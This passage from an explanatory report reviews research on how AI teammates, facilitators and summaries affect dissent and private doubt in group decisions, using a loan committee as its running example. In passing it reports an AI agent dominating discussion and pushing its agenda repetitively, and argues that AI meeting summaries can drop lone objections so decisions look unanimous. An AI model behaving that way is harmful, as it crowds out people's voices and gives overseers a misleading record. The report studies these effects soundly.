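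The most plausible substantive explanation is that people can often prove the answer to a puzzle. Suppose an AI is wrong and each of three group members has an independent 40% chance of finding the right answer. If anyone who finds it can prove it to the others, the group will be right 78% of the time. If nobody can prove the answer and the majority decides, the group will be right only 35% of the time, less often than one person alone. Predicting whether a stranger will reoffend is closer to the second case, because a member may have a good argument for a prediction but can't show during the discussion that it is correct.

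Being able to check an answer helps only if someone checks it. The flight crews could have found every error by looking at an instrument they knew was accurate, but pairs still made as many errors as individuals. Unlike the crews and the chat groups, the puzzle-solving students each had to attempt an answer before seeing the AI's. That may have mattered as much as the kind of task, because it gave every team four opinions that the AI had not influenced.

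The requirement to agree probably matters too, though the evidence is less clear. The chat groups could not continue until everyone selected the same prediction, which gave them a reason to use COMPAS as a tiebreaker. The puzzle teams also had to agree on one answer, under tighter time limits, and still showed less automation bias. Having to agree may push a group towards the AI's answer mainly when members have no better way to resolve a disagreement.

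Two newer studies do not resolve the conflict. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) studied parole decisions, which panels often make, but each of their 48 participants decided alone. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a field experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed products alone or with a colleague, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. This comparison of work quality does not show whether two people catch more of an AI system's errors than one.

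A loan decision combines both kinds of problem. Nobody on the committee can prove that the applicant will default, so the committee may defer to the AI's forecast. But a member who knows about the applicant's troubled customer can show the others that customer's accounts, and they can check whether the AI used them.

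## How AI in the discussion changes what members say to each other

The loan committee member who knows about the applicant's troubled customer can correct the AI only by telling the others. If an AI system takes part in the meeting, runs it or summarises it, this could go wrong in several ways. The AI may take up so much of the meeting that the member never gets to mention the customer. The member may mention the customer, but everyone may reply to the AI instead. Or the member may have time to speak and attentive colleagues, and still decide to say nothing.

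Most experiments on AI in group discussions measured how much people talked or how they responded to one another, and did not look for doubts that members kept to themselves. A transcript can show that members talked less and responded to each other less, but not whether a silent member privately disagrees.

### Two students and an AI

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), by Nia Nixon of the University of California, Irvine, and colleagues, describes an experiment about a mountain rescue. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), teams of undergraduates had about 18 minutes in a text chat to decide whether to send rescuers to a climber stranded in a storm. Midway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen teams had three students each. The other 16 had two students and an AI called Clever Lamarr, which ran on Google's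 Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and had instructions to act as a peer rather than a helpful assistant.

The researchers used Group Communication Analysis, which compares each message with the writer's own earlier messages and with everyone else's. It measures how much each person contributes, how much new information they add and how much meaning they pack into each message. It also measures *responsivity*, which is how much a person picks up on teammates' contributions, and *social impact*, which is how much teammates pick up on theirs.

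The AI contributed the most in all 16 of its teams, but it added less new information than the students did, and its messages carried less meaning. The students did not ignore it. Its responsivity and social impact were not significantly different from theirs. The clearest differences were between students who had an AI teammate and students who did not:

| Students' average | With an AI teammate | In all-human teams |
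|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Social impact | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Sense of belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

Responsivity and social impact were both about a third lower in the AI teams than in the all-human teams. Each student in the AI teams also contributed less, and felt less strongly that members shared voice and influence equally. The difference in belonging was borderline statistically significant. However, what students in the AI teams did write contained about as much new information as what students wrote in the all-human teams. The gap did not widen during the session, so the researchers concluded that the effect was immediate.

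The main weakness of the experiment is that the AI teams had one fewer human, and two people may respond to each other differently from three whether or not an AI is present. To isolate the AI's effect, the researchers would have needed teams of two students without an AI, or teams of three students with one.

The AI's share of the conversation could also reduce how often students reply to each other, even if no one becomes more reluctant to respond. Suppose the AI writes half of the messages and each of the two students writes a quarter. Two thirds of the messages a student could answer then come from the AI, so a student who answers everyone equally readily would direct only a third of their replies to the other student. In an all-human team, every reply goes to a student.

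Students felt less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation (a correlation of −0.52). There were only 16 teams, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.81 to −0.03. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, points out that the researchers did not vary how much the AI talked, so they cannot say that this caused the feeling. Students who felt undervalued for some other reason may have typed less, which would have left the AI with a larger share. Graffius concludes that the experiment is evidence about one talkative AI persona that added little information, not about AI teammates in general. This seems right, especially as the model was small even for 2025.

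None of these measures shows whether a student held back an objection. Replying less to each other could still matter to people with doubts, because they often find one another through replies. If a member of the loan committee mentions the troubled customer and a colleague says "that worries me too", both learn that they are not alone. If the AI answers first with a paragraph on customer risk, the committee may move on before the colleague says anything. The member has voiced the doubt and got an answer, but still doesn't know that anyone shares it.

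### Other AI teammates

An earlier study from the same university, *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), also found that the AI dominated in teams that included an autonomous agent built on GPT-4. The agent often took charge of planning and decision-making, and it pushed its agenda wordily and repetitively. The people working with it used more language about social processes, which suggests that they took on the social side of the work. This does not contradict the rescue experiment, because someone who writes "thanks everyone, let's decide together" is using social language without taking up anyone's idea.

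Two other studies suggest that people talk less or exchange ideas less when an AI takes part. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), human-only teams talked longer and more often than teams in which an AI served as one of the pilots, and the AI talked more than its human teammates. But people steering a craft together talk mainly to coordinate their actions, so this is weak evidence of how freely they would discuss a loan. *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial in which undergraduates solved problems in an online chat, found that human-only teams reported more mutual learning and more inclusive consideration of ideas. These findings reflect the students' impressions of the discussion and don't measure what they left out.

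The AI's manner also matters. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes groups of three whose members did not know that one of them might be an AI. When the AI was contrarian, the others felt less safe speaking up and the discussion was worse. When it was supportive, the discussion improved, but how safe they felt did not change. This suggests that an AI devil's advocate might discourage dissent, although people may react less strongly if they know it is an AI.

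None of this shows whether people would adapt to an AI teammate over time. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams over five weeks and analysed four of their weekly sessions, each about ten minutes long. The software limited the AI to about 30% of the turns. In nine teams, the AI challenged quick agreement with what-if questions. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to contribute and pointed out ideas the group had overlooked, but it could not propose solutions or judge ideas.

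Students rated the supportive AI less helpful than the challenging one in every session, and some described it as a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". Yet teams with the supportive AI came to rate their own teamwork more highly, starting below the other teams and finishing above them. The ratings covered whether members had combined different ideas, built on each other's ideas and addressed disagreements.

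The AI may have gradually taught these teams to include everyone, or the students may have bonded over their irritation with it. Nixon and colleagues found some support for the second explanation, since the teams that rated the AI least helpful improved the most, but 17 teams were too few to tell the two explanations apart.

Students also rated the AI as more helpful in sessions where it wrote more. In the rescue experiment, students felt less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation. Both findings are correlations from small studies, but they suggest that an organisation should not decide how much an AI writes by asking members how helpful it is. Members could sincerely rate it as very helpful while contributing less themselves.

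Students used fewer words of agreement, such as "yes" and "OK", when they replied to the AI than when they replied to each other. But the supportive AI could not propose anything and the challenging AI mostly asked questions, so students had little to agree with. The difference therefore doesn't show that people feel little pressure to agree with an AI. They might respond differently if it recommended approving a loan.

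The five-week study had no human-only teams. It can show that two kinds of AI affected teams differently over time, but not whether students would have talked or responded to each other more without an AI.

### Using the AI's words without trusting it

People can also start to sound like an AI system without meaning to endorse it. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, tested this in two experiments. In one, 97 people used ChatGPT to help answer five customer complaints. The researchers had secretly instructed it to be warm and empathetic with some participants and formal with others. The empathetic version often used "sorry", while the formal one often used "regarding". Each participant then discussed the work face to face with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used.

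People who have just answered customer complaints will use words such as "response" whether or not they used an AI. The researchers therefore compared each participant's speech with the words their own version of ChatGPT had shown them, and with words the other version had shown someone else. The average utterance contained 3.00 words from the participant's own version and 2.79 from the other, a difference of about one word in every five utterances. The effect is small but probably not due to chance (p = 0.02).

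In the other experiment, 20 teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes on a video call solving a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. A voice assistant called the Puzzle Master, which was really a set of recordings, gave hints at fixed times. Some teams heard useful hints and others heard misleading or irrelevant ones. The voice was human for some teams and robotic for others.

Riedl and colleagues tracked what the teams called each object before and after the assistant named it, using objects it had not just mentioned for comparison. On average, teams used the assistant's names for the main features of the puzzle 6 percentage points more often after hearing them. The increase was 15 points when the assistant was helpful and had a human voice.

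Unhelpful assistants had little effect on what teams called the main features, but they did affect what teams called incidental objects, such as the gems on the chests. After hearing an unhelpful assistant's names for these objects, teams used them about 11 points more often, while teams with a helpful assistant used its names 16 points less often. The researchers have no obvious explanation for that decrease, and the result comes from only two kinds of object, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere.

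Most participants did not think the assistant was especially capable or authoritative, and the researchers report that people adopted its language even when they said they had little trust in it. Adopting its language is not preference falsification, because someone who starts to say "gem" instead of "diamond" has not claimed to believe the assistant's hints. A researcher who took shared vocabulary as a sign of agreement would therefore overestimate how much the team trusted the AI.

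Members who borrow an AI's wording could still weaken their objections without meaning to. Suppose an AI report on the loan refers to "customer concentration", a standard term for relying heavily on a few customers. A member who meant to say "their largest customer may go bankrupt" might instead say "I have a question about customer concentration". Colleagues may hear a routine query, because the term applies whether or not those customers are in financial trouble. Neither experiment tested whether an AI's vocabulary has this effect.

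### AI facilitators

An AI facilitator's usual job is to get other people to talk. Two large experiments compared groups with and without one. Both kept the number of ordinary members the same, which avoids the main weakness of the rescue experiment.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Mohammed Alsobay and colleagues gave 281 groups of five a hidden-profile task. Each group had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three imaginary cities to host a sporting event. The members' separate facts made Myloria look best, but all the facts together favoured Eldoron. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a one-time reminder to share what they knew, and others had a facilitator that knew none of the facts, either an extra participant or GPT-4o. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

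| | No facilitator | Reminder | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts mentioned, compared with no facilitator | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups in which every member shared a fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups shared more facts with the AI facilitator present than under any of the alternatives, mainly because the quietest members shared more. Members sent about as many messages as they did without it. An AI in the discussion can therefore make what people say more informative without reducing how much they say.

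The AI-facilitated groups did not choose better, and the differences in the last row could easily be due to chance. If groups had simply counted the good and bad facts they mentioned, 63% of the AI-facilitated groups and 60% of the unfacilitated groups would have chosen Eldoron. This means that many groups had heard enough to choose well even without facilitation. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that members gave too much weight to facts about Myloria, the city each of them had favoured at the start.

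About 68% of the AI's messages addressed a member by name, compared with 25% of the human facilitators'. The human facilitators were ordinary participants who may have felt awkward about singling people out. The researchers think being called on in front of the group pressured quiet members to join in.

Asking quiet members for their views probably works well when they are distracted or think they have nothing to add, but it may work badly when they are afraid. A member who doubts an AI-backed loan can avoid lying by staying silent. If the facilitator asks for that member's opinion while the chair is listening, the member has to object openly, change the subject or express support they do not feel. The facilitator could turn self-censorship into preference falsification, and the transcript would show better participation. The city experiment could not detect this because strangers discussing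 imaginary cities had little to fear from one another.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 879 people help make a real decision about how to divide $7,200 among nine charities. Groups of three considered three charities at a time. Each person proposed a split alone, discussed it with the others by text for five minutes, and then proposed a final split alone.

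In the larger of two studies, 225 groups each had one discussion without AI and one with each of two AI facilitators. One facilitator mainly summarised, while the other asked questions when it detected a problem from a list it had been given. The problem it detected most often, 636 times, was that members had agreed too soon or without giving reasons.

| | No facilitator | Summarising AI | Questioning AI |
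|---|---|---|---|
| Human messages per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in members' number of messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Share given to the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement within the groups. Agreement had little room to rise, because members of many groups ended up with identical splits anyway. Participation was no more equal, and people sent about one fewer message per discussion, a drop small enough to be due to chance. These effects are much milder than those in the rescue experiment, which suggests that the strong effects there came partly from the smaller number of students or from an AI that acted as a peer with opinions.

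The facilitators did change where some of the money went. Three members who all give a charity 40% agree exactly as much as three who all give it 34.5%, so a facilitator can move the decision without changing the measure of consensus. After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators often repeated an unusual proposal from one member, which made it seem more legitimate or gave the group a number to start from. They had not planned this analysis in detail and treat the result as exploratory.

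Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. The researchers call this an "illusion of inclusion", because neither the number of messages nor the survey answers showed an improvement. The term may be slightly harsh, because a facilitator can give a quiet member's idea more influence by repeating it, even if the member writes no more, and message counts would miss this. But participants did not report feeling more heard when they rated each discussion separately, so their later praise for inclusion is weak evidence that anyone had more say.

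Participants who liked the summarising AI most often praised the structure it gave the discussion, and those who liked the questioning AI most often praised its questions. Inclusion was also not the main attraction of either facilitator on its own. In the smaller study, which compared three models, participants preferred the two wordiest. Those two wrote more than 80% of the words in their discussions, and people sent fewer messages with them than with the third.

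Because participants entered their splits alone, this experiment came closer than most to measuring private judgement. However, the researchers had promised groups more influence over the money if their members agreed. Someone who disliked the group's plan therefore had a reason to enter it anyway, out of strategy rather than fear of what colleagues thought.

### AI-induced silence

Surveys can cover real meetings, where members have careers and relationships to protect. In *Exploring the Antecedents and Consequences of AI-Induced Silence*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) surveyed professionals who had taken part in team discussions supported by generative AI. They define AI-induced silence as team members expressing themselves less when AI output enters the discussion.

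They propose that people fall silent because they worry about how others will judge them, because their team already has a habit of silence, or because the AI's output fits what they think. They expect all three effects to be stronger where generative AI is part of everyday work. They also expect silent members to become less willing to share knowledge and less interested in the task.

A member who stays silent for fear of colleagues' judgement may be hiding a doubt, while one who stays silent because the AI's analysis matches their own view has no doubt to hide and may be saving everyone time. Counting both as AI-induced silence is reasonable for a study of communication, but a high score would not show that members privately disagreed with what the AI produced.

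Self-reports also make it hard to establish what the AI caused. People have to estimate how much they would have said without it, and they may blame a new tool for a habit they already had. Asch's subjects underestimated how often they had given in to the majority, so people may be equally poor at remembering when they held back. Someone who is unhappy at work may also report more silence, more fear of judgement and less interest in the task for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers could easily mistake the correlation between these answers for an effect of AI.

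Such surveys would be more useful if they asked about a particular decision. Soon after a meeting, a researcher could ask members whether they had a concern they did not raise, what it was, and how many colleagues they think shared it. Comparing the answers within a committee would show whether members had hidden the same doubt from one another.

### What a summary leaves out

Even if a member speaks up, the record may omit the objection. Safahi (2026), in *The Summary Drops the Dissent*, argues that AI summaries keep what many people said and drop what one person said once. Objections often come from one person who lets them go when nobody takes them up, so the summary makes the decision look unanimous. The paper is an opinion essay based on long experience of meetings and does not measure how often summaries omit objections.

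The argument would apply even if most members of a committee objected. Suppose the three doubters on the loan committee all speak up, but one mentions the applicant's largest customer, another the quality of the accounts, and the third rising interest rates. A summary that kept only points made by at least two people would omit all three objections. A director who missed the meeting would read that the committee discussed the loan and supported it.

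The available experiments do not show that AI always favours the majority. The summarising facilitator in the charity experiment seems to have favoured minority views when it repeated unusual proposals. The Habermas Machine also gave minority views more than their proportional share in its revised statements, after collecting everyone's written critiques. This may be because both systems had clear material to work with. A proposal such as "Give 60% to the animal charity" is easy to repeat, and a written critique is easy to recognise as one. It is easier to leave out a tentative doubt, such as "I'm not sure this works", that someone says once near the end of an hour-long discussion.

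Researchers could test this directly with fairly few resources. They could insert an objection into the transcript of a real meeting, vary how often and how firmly someone states it, and check whether different systems include it in their summaries. To see whether omissions mislead readers, they could then ask people who had read only the summary how many members they thought had doubts.

Safahi recommends asking the AI who disagreed and what they said, and reports that it usually answers well. He also asks colleagues to include the minority view in the notes, with the names of those who held it, even when it lost. Later readers then know whom to ask, and someone who turns out to have been right gets credit. But a chair who resents the objection also has a permanent record of who made it. Members who expect this may decide not to object, so a committee might hear more doubts if the notes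 recorded objections without names.

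## Do private first judgements and anonymous input bring doubts out?

A committee can protect doubters by hiding who said what or by recording each member's view before anyone else can influence it. Committees used both methods long before AI, and the best-known test of them used Asch's line task.

### Hiding names and writing answers down

Deutsch and Gerard asked 101 New York University students to match lines while three other people unanimously gave wrong answers on some trials. Each student judged one series with the lines in view and another from memory, and the others were wrong on 24 trials across the two series.

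In the face-to-face version, students heard three confederates speak. In the anonymous version, students sat behind partitions and pressed buttons. Each was told that they would answer third of four and that the lights on their panel showed the others' choices, but an assistant controlled the lights.

Some students also wrote down an answer before learning what the others had chosen. They wrote it on an unsigned sheet they later threw away, a signed sheet they handed in, or a pad that wiped clean after each trial so nobody else could read the answer.

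| Before giving their answer, students | Average errors face to face | Average errors when anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 7.08 (30%) | 5.92 (25%) |
| Wrote on the erasable pad | – | 3.90 (16%) |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet | 1.67 (7%) | 1.37 (6%) |
| Wrote on a signed sheet | 2.52 (11%) | 1.38 (6%) |
| Wrote nothing, but competed for a group prize | – | 12.47 (52%) |

Anonymity alone removed only about a sixth of the errors. This suggests that most of the students' errors came from informational influence, because they made them even when nobody could see who was answering. But many students did not realise that their answers were anonymous to the others, so the true benefit may be larger. Deutsch and Gerard report a highly significant difference, but if their students varied as much as Asch's subjects did, a gap of 1.2 errors between two groups of 13 could easily be due to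 chance.

Writing an answer down first helped much more. Face to face, the unsigned sheet reduced errors by about three quarters. Deutsch and Gerard attribute this to people feeling that they should stand by their own judgement, especially if others might find out that they abandoned it. The erasable pad removed the risk of others finding out and reduced errors by only a third. They suspect that students with the unsigned sheet behaved as if someone might still read it.

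Errors more than doubled when the researchers promised theatre tickets to every member of the five most accurate groups, even though answers were anonymous. Seven of the 15 students mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, while nobody in the comparison group did. Yet copying a wrong answer made the group less likely to win. The students may also have thought that people competing for a prize were trying harder and were more likely to be right. If loyalty was the main cause, however, hiding names will not fully protect doubters on a close-knit committee.

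The experiment measured the answers students gave, by voice or by button, but not what they privately thought afterwards or what they believed about the others. Deutsch and Gerard also considered influence from a "computing machine" and concluded that it "could hardly be called a normative influence". If they are right, doubters need anonymity from their colleagues rather than from the AI, while making a first judgement before seeing the AI's output protects them from its informational influence.

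### Four ways to collect private views

*Sealed first judgements* are the simplest form of pre-commitment. The chair circulates the loan file without the AI's recommendation. Each member sends an estimate and the main reason for it to someone outside the discussion, such as the company secretary, who releases the recommendation only after everyone has replied. Members can still change their minds, but the committee has a record of their first judgements.

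The *Delphi method*, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, adds anonymous feedback. Experts answer separately, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons without naming who gave them, and the experts revise their answers. They repeat this until the answers stop changing much.

Suppose five members put the chance that a loan will default at 5%, 6%, 10%, 30% and 35%. The coordinator reports a median of 10% and passes on a note about the applicant's troubled customer. In the next round, the members answer 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 30%. The three members with the lowest estimates have moved above the old median, towards the minority who gave the highest, which suggests that the note persuaded them. If the two highest estimates had instead fallen to 10%, it would be hard to tell whether those members had changed their minds or given in.

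A *secret ballot* hides how each member votes. It usually comes after the discussion, when members may already have drawn false conclusions from one another's silence. It also lets people vote for selfish or badly thought-out reasons without defending them. *Improving Deliberations by Reducing Misrepresentation effects* (Imbert, Boyer-Kassem and colleagues, 2018) notes that the rules of several European scientific agencies do not mention secret votes on scientific decisions and can require names beside opinions.

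They also describe a compromise that the US Food and Drug Administration adopted for its advisory committees in 2007. Members vote without seeing one another's votes, then disclose and explain their own. This stops them from copying earlier voters, but a member who fears the chair's reaction still knows that the chair will learn how they voted.

*Asking members to predict others' answers* can reveal pluralistic ignorance. Each member privately answers two questions: "Would you approve this loan?" and "What percentage of the committee would approve it?" Suppose six members of a ten-person committee say yes, but the average prediction is 80%. Four members have doubts, while the committee expected two on average. A secret ballot would have shown the four doubters, but not that members had underestimated their number.

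Drazen Prelec and colleagues proposed using the predictions to choose the answer. Their "surprisingly popular" rule selects whichever answer gets more votes than people predicted. Here "no" gets 40% against a prediction of 20%, so the rule selects "no" even though most members would approve the loan.

Suppose, for example, that 90% of members would approve a good loan and 60% would approve a bad one, because most of them see only a flattering summary. Members know these percentages and initially think good and bad loans are equally likely.

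- A member whose evidence favours the loan gives it a 60% chance of being good, and so predicts 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78% approval.
- A member whose evidence counts against it gives it a 20% chance, and predicts 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66% approval.

If the loan is bad, 60% approve it, but the average prediction is that about 73% will, so "no" is surprisingly popular. If the loan is good, 90% approve it, but the average prediction is about 77%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular. A majority vote would approve the loan in both cases, while choosing the surprisingly popular answer gives the right decision in both.

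A gap between votes and predictions is a good reason to discuss the loan again, but not enough to reject it. This rule depends on members having a good idea of how people vote on good and bad loans, and on the doubters knowing something the others do not. If members misjudge one another, "no" can get more votes than they predicted even when the loan is sound. On a committee of five, one vote also changes the result by 20 percentage points.

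### When the Federal Reserve lost its privacy

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, shows what can happen when members lose privacy. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members expected the same for future meetings. The chair, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

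*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) used software to measure what members talked about between 1989 and 1997. It separates the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare for weeks, from the discussion of interest rates, in which they respond to the chair's proposal. In the interest rate discussion, the average member made 6.3 statements per meeting before the change and about one fewer afterwards. Members also asked fewer questions and cited more numbers.

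Changes in the economy could have caused some of this, so the researchers compared members by their years of experience at the Federal Reserve. They expected a stronger reaction from newcomers, who had more to prove. In the discussion of the economy, newcomers increased their use of numbers more than colleagues with 20 more years of experience did, and the difference was half of the earlier average. They also brought up a wider range of topics. In the discussion of interest rates, newcomers spoke less often than before relative to veterans, kept to fewer topics and seemed less likely to dissent.

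The evidence on dissent is weaker than it sounds, because Hansen and colleagues predicted dissent from the topics members discussed. When they used a direct record of whether members had voiced disagreement with Greenspan, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant. An earlier study by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that the committee as a whole voiced less dissent after the change, but its before-and-after comparison could not rule out other causes.

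Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation probably outweighed the increase in conformity. The topics newcomers raised became better predictors of what their colleagues, including Greenspan, later discussed. This measures influence, but it doesn't show whether the committee set better interest rates or what members privately thought.

These results suggest that a committee should be selective about what it makes anonymous. Putting members' names on their analyses of the loan file could encourage them to prepare, and keeping their votes on the loan anonymous could make it easier to disagree with the chair.

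### How the order of speaking can change a decision

Imbert and colleagues used a computer simulation to study groups whose members hide their views, because researchers can rarely track private opinions during a real meeting. Each simulated member has a private view between 0 (strongly against) and 1 (strongly in favour). Members speak in turn, and lean towards what they have heard:

adjusted view = (1 − α) × private view + α × average of the views already expressed

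The number α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pressure to conform. Members can say only yes, which counts as 0.75, or no, which counts as 0.25. They say yes if their adjusted view is above 0.5.

Suppose α is 0.5 and the last of five members has a private view of 0.3. If the other four have said yes, the adjusted view is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.525, so this member also says yes. If one of the four has said no, the adjusted view falls to about 0.46 and this member says no, so one ally is enough, as it was for Asch's subjects.

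The researchers compared the spoken majority with the majority that a secret ballot would have produced. After one round in a group of five, the two majorities differed in 2% of decisions when α was 0.1, 16% when it was 0.5 and 31% when it was 0.7. The highest possible average is 50%. Once α is above two thirds, everyone copies the first speaker.

Going round the table again helped, because members who had hidden their doubts could respond to dissent that came after their turn. With α at 0.5, three rounds reduced the share of distorted decisions to about a third of its level after one round. Further rounds made little difference. Distortion after one round could be 2.5 times as high when members spoke in order of their views as when they spoke in random order. Members might speak in order of their views if allies sat together or the chair called on supporters first.

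Letting members express degrees of support reduced distortion after three rounds from 31% to 10–12% when α was 0.7, because members could disagree mildly, but raised it from 0.9% to 3–4% when α was 0.3. A finer scale therefore seems most useful where the pressure is strong, although members could exaggerate their views to sway the group.

The simulation did not include an AI, but its formula can show what might happen if members treated an AI recommendation to approve as the opinion of a colleague who always speaks first. With α at 0.5 and one round of speaking, a committee of five would approve 74% of proposals, although a private majority favoured only 50%. At least 24% of decisions would be distorted, compared with 16% without the AI. The 24% figure is probably an overestimate for most committees, since the experiments with robots and online advice give little reason to think that people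 feel as much pressure from a machine as from a colleague.

Imbert and colleagues assumed that private views never change, whereas the model of tight and loose cultures described earlier allows them to change. They also assumed that people vote honestly in a secret ballot. Their results therefore show how much distortion a perfect ballot would remove, but don't measure how well real ballots work. They did not test their recommendations on people.

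### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People can record a private judgement before they see the AI's output, as well as before they hear colleagues' opinions. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues included this among several designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Together, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people a recommendation and an explanation, but people liked the most effective designs least.

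In a 2022 experiment with veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found a drawback to answering before seeing the AI's advice. Radiologists who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The puzzle-solving student teams described earlier showed a similar pattern when they talked before seeing the AI's answer. Committing to an answer first seems to make people rely less on the AI without making them better at judging when it is right.

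Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined a way round this problem, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree:

1. One person and an AI judge the case separately, and neither answer affects the other.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's advice, and that person's answer decides it.

The researchers used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions about skin cancer, deepfakes, news headlines and other subjects. They paired up people who had judged the same case without AI, worked out what each pair would have decided with the tree, and compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It also beat AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. The three comparisons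 in which it did worse all involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task that people working alone got right only 51% of the time.

People who received advice tended to stick with their own answer, while the tree gave the decision to someone who had no earlier answer to defend:

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | AI as adviser | Hybrid confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right: final answer matched it | 34% | 71% |
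| AI was wrong: final answer rejected it | 80% | 47% |

The tree therefore accepted more of the AI's correct answers, but also more of its wrong ones. This improved accuracy overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. An organisation that worries mainly about a rare but disastrous AI error might prefer the adviser.

The loan example used earlier, with an AI that is right 75% of the time, members who are right 60% of the time and independent errors, shows how this works. The tree is right whenever at least two of the three judgements are:

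0.6 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 72%

A member who received the AI's advice and responded to it at the rates in the table would be right 67% of the time. Both figures are lower than the 75% the committee would get by always following the AI. The tree is a better way to combine the AI with a person, but it does not guarantee a better result than the AI alone.

The comparison also favours the tree slightly, because the tree can include a second person and the adviser design cannot. The tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for this role. Among people who were least accurate on their own, the tree beat AI advice by 17 percentage points when the second person was a high performer, but did slightly worse when the second person was a low performer.

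The tree appeals to a committee worried about hidden doubts because nobody knows what the AI recommended, so nobody has to contradict it. But the datasets contain individuals' answers and no live discussions, so they do not show what people would say in front of colleagues or believe about one another. In a real organisation, the second person would know that someone had disagreed with the AI, and might guess which answer was the AI's. Nobody looks at the file again when the first person and the AI make the same mistake, which would happen in 10% of cases in the loan example.

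### What European law requires

The current text of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. The Act also requires a second human check in one kind of case.

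A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the requirement is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is important because police and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems.

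None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a starting date of 2 December 2027 for the group of high-risk systems that includes biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. But providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

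The value of a second check depends on what "separately" means in practice. If each person would wrongly confirm 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both would confirm only 1%. If the second person always accepts the first one's conclusion, the figure stays at 10%. Article 14 does not require either person to examine the images before learning that the AI found a match, nor does it bar the second from knowing what the first decided. Adding a second person did not reduce errors among the flight-simulator crews described earlier.

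The requirement to be aware of automation bias may achieve even less on its own, because training did not help the flight crews notice problems that the automated aid had missed. Article 14 also does not require organisations to collect private judgements, so a committee could comply and still vote 5 to 0 for a loan that three members doubt.

### What privacy costs

Anonymity can hide who knows most. Suppose a committee of five includes a specialist who is right 80% of the time and four members who are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. If the committee counts five anonymous votes equally, it will be right 75% of the time. If it knows which vote is the specialist's, its best rule is to follow that vote unless all four others disagree, which would make it right 81% of the time. Asking members for evidence as well as votes would recover some of this loss, because a note about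 a customer in trouble, for example, is useful whoever wrote it.

The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that anonymity can also make members less careful. A member whose name isn't attached to a judgement has less reason to read the file closely. Regulators or shareholders may also want to know who approved a loan that went wrong.

A small committee may not be able to promise anonymity. If a chair votes yes and the result is 4 to 1 against, the chair knows how everyone voted. Written comments, like the junior's message about the troubled customer in the earlier example, can also reveal who wrote them. It would help if the secretary combined similar comments, as long as the summary kept objections that only one person raised and, unlike the AI relay, made clear that the comments came from members.

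### A procedure for a meeting

A committee could combine these methods in the procedure below. Researchers have tested few of its steps with AI and have not tested it as a whole.

| Step | Have researchers tested it with AI? |
|---|---|
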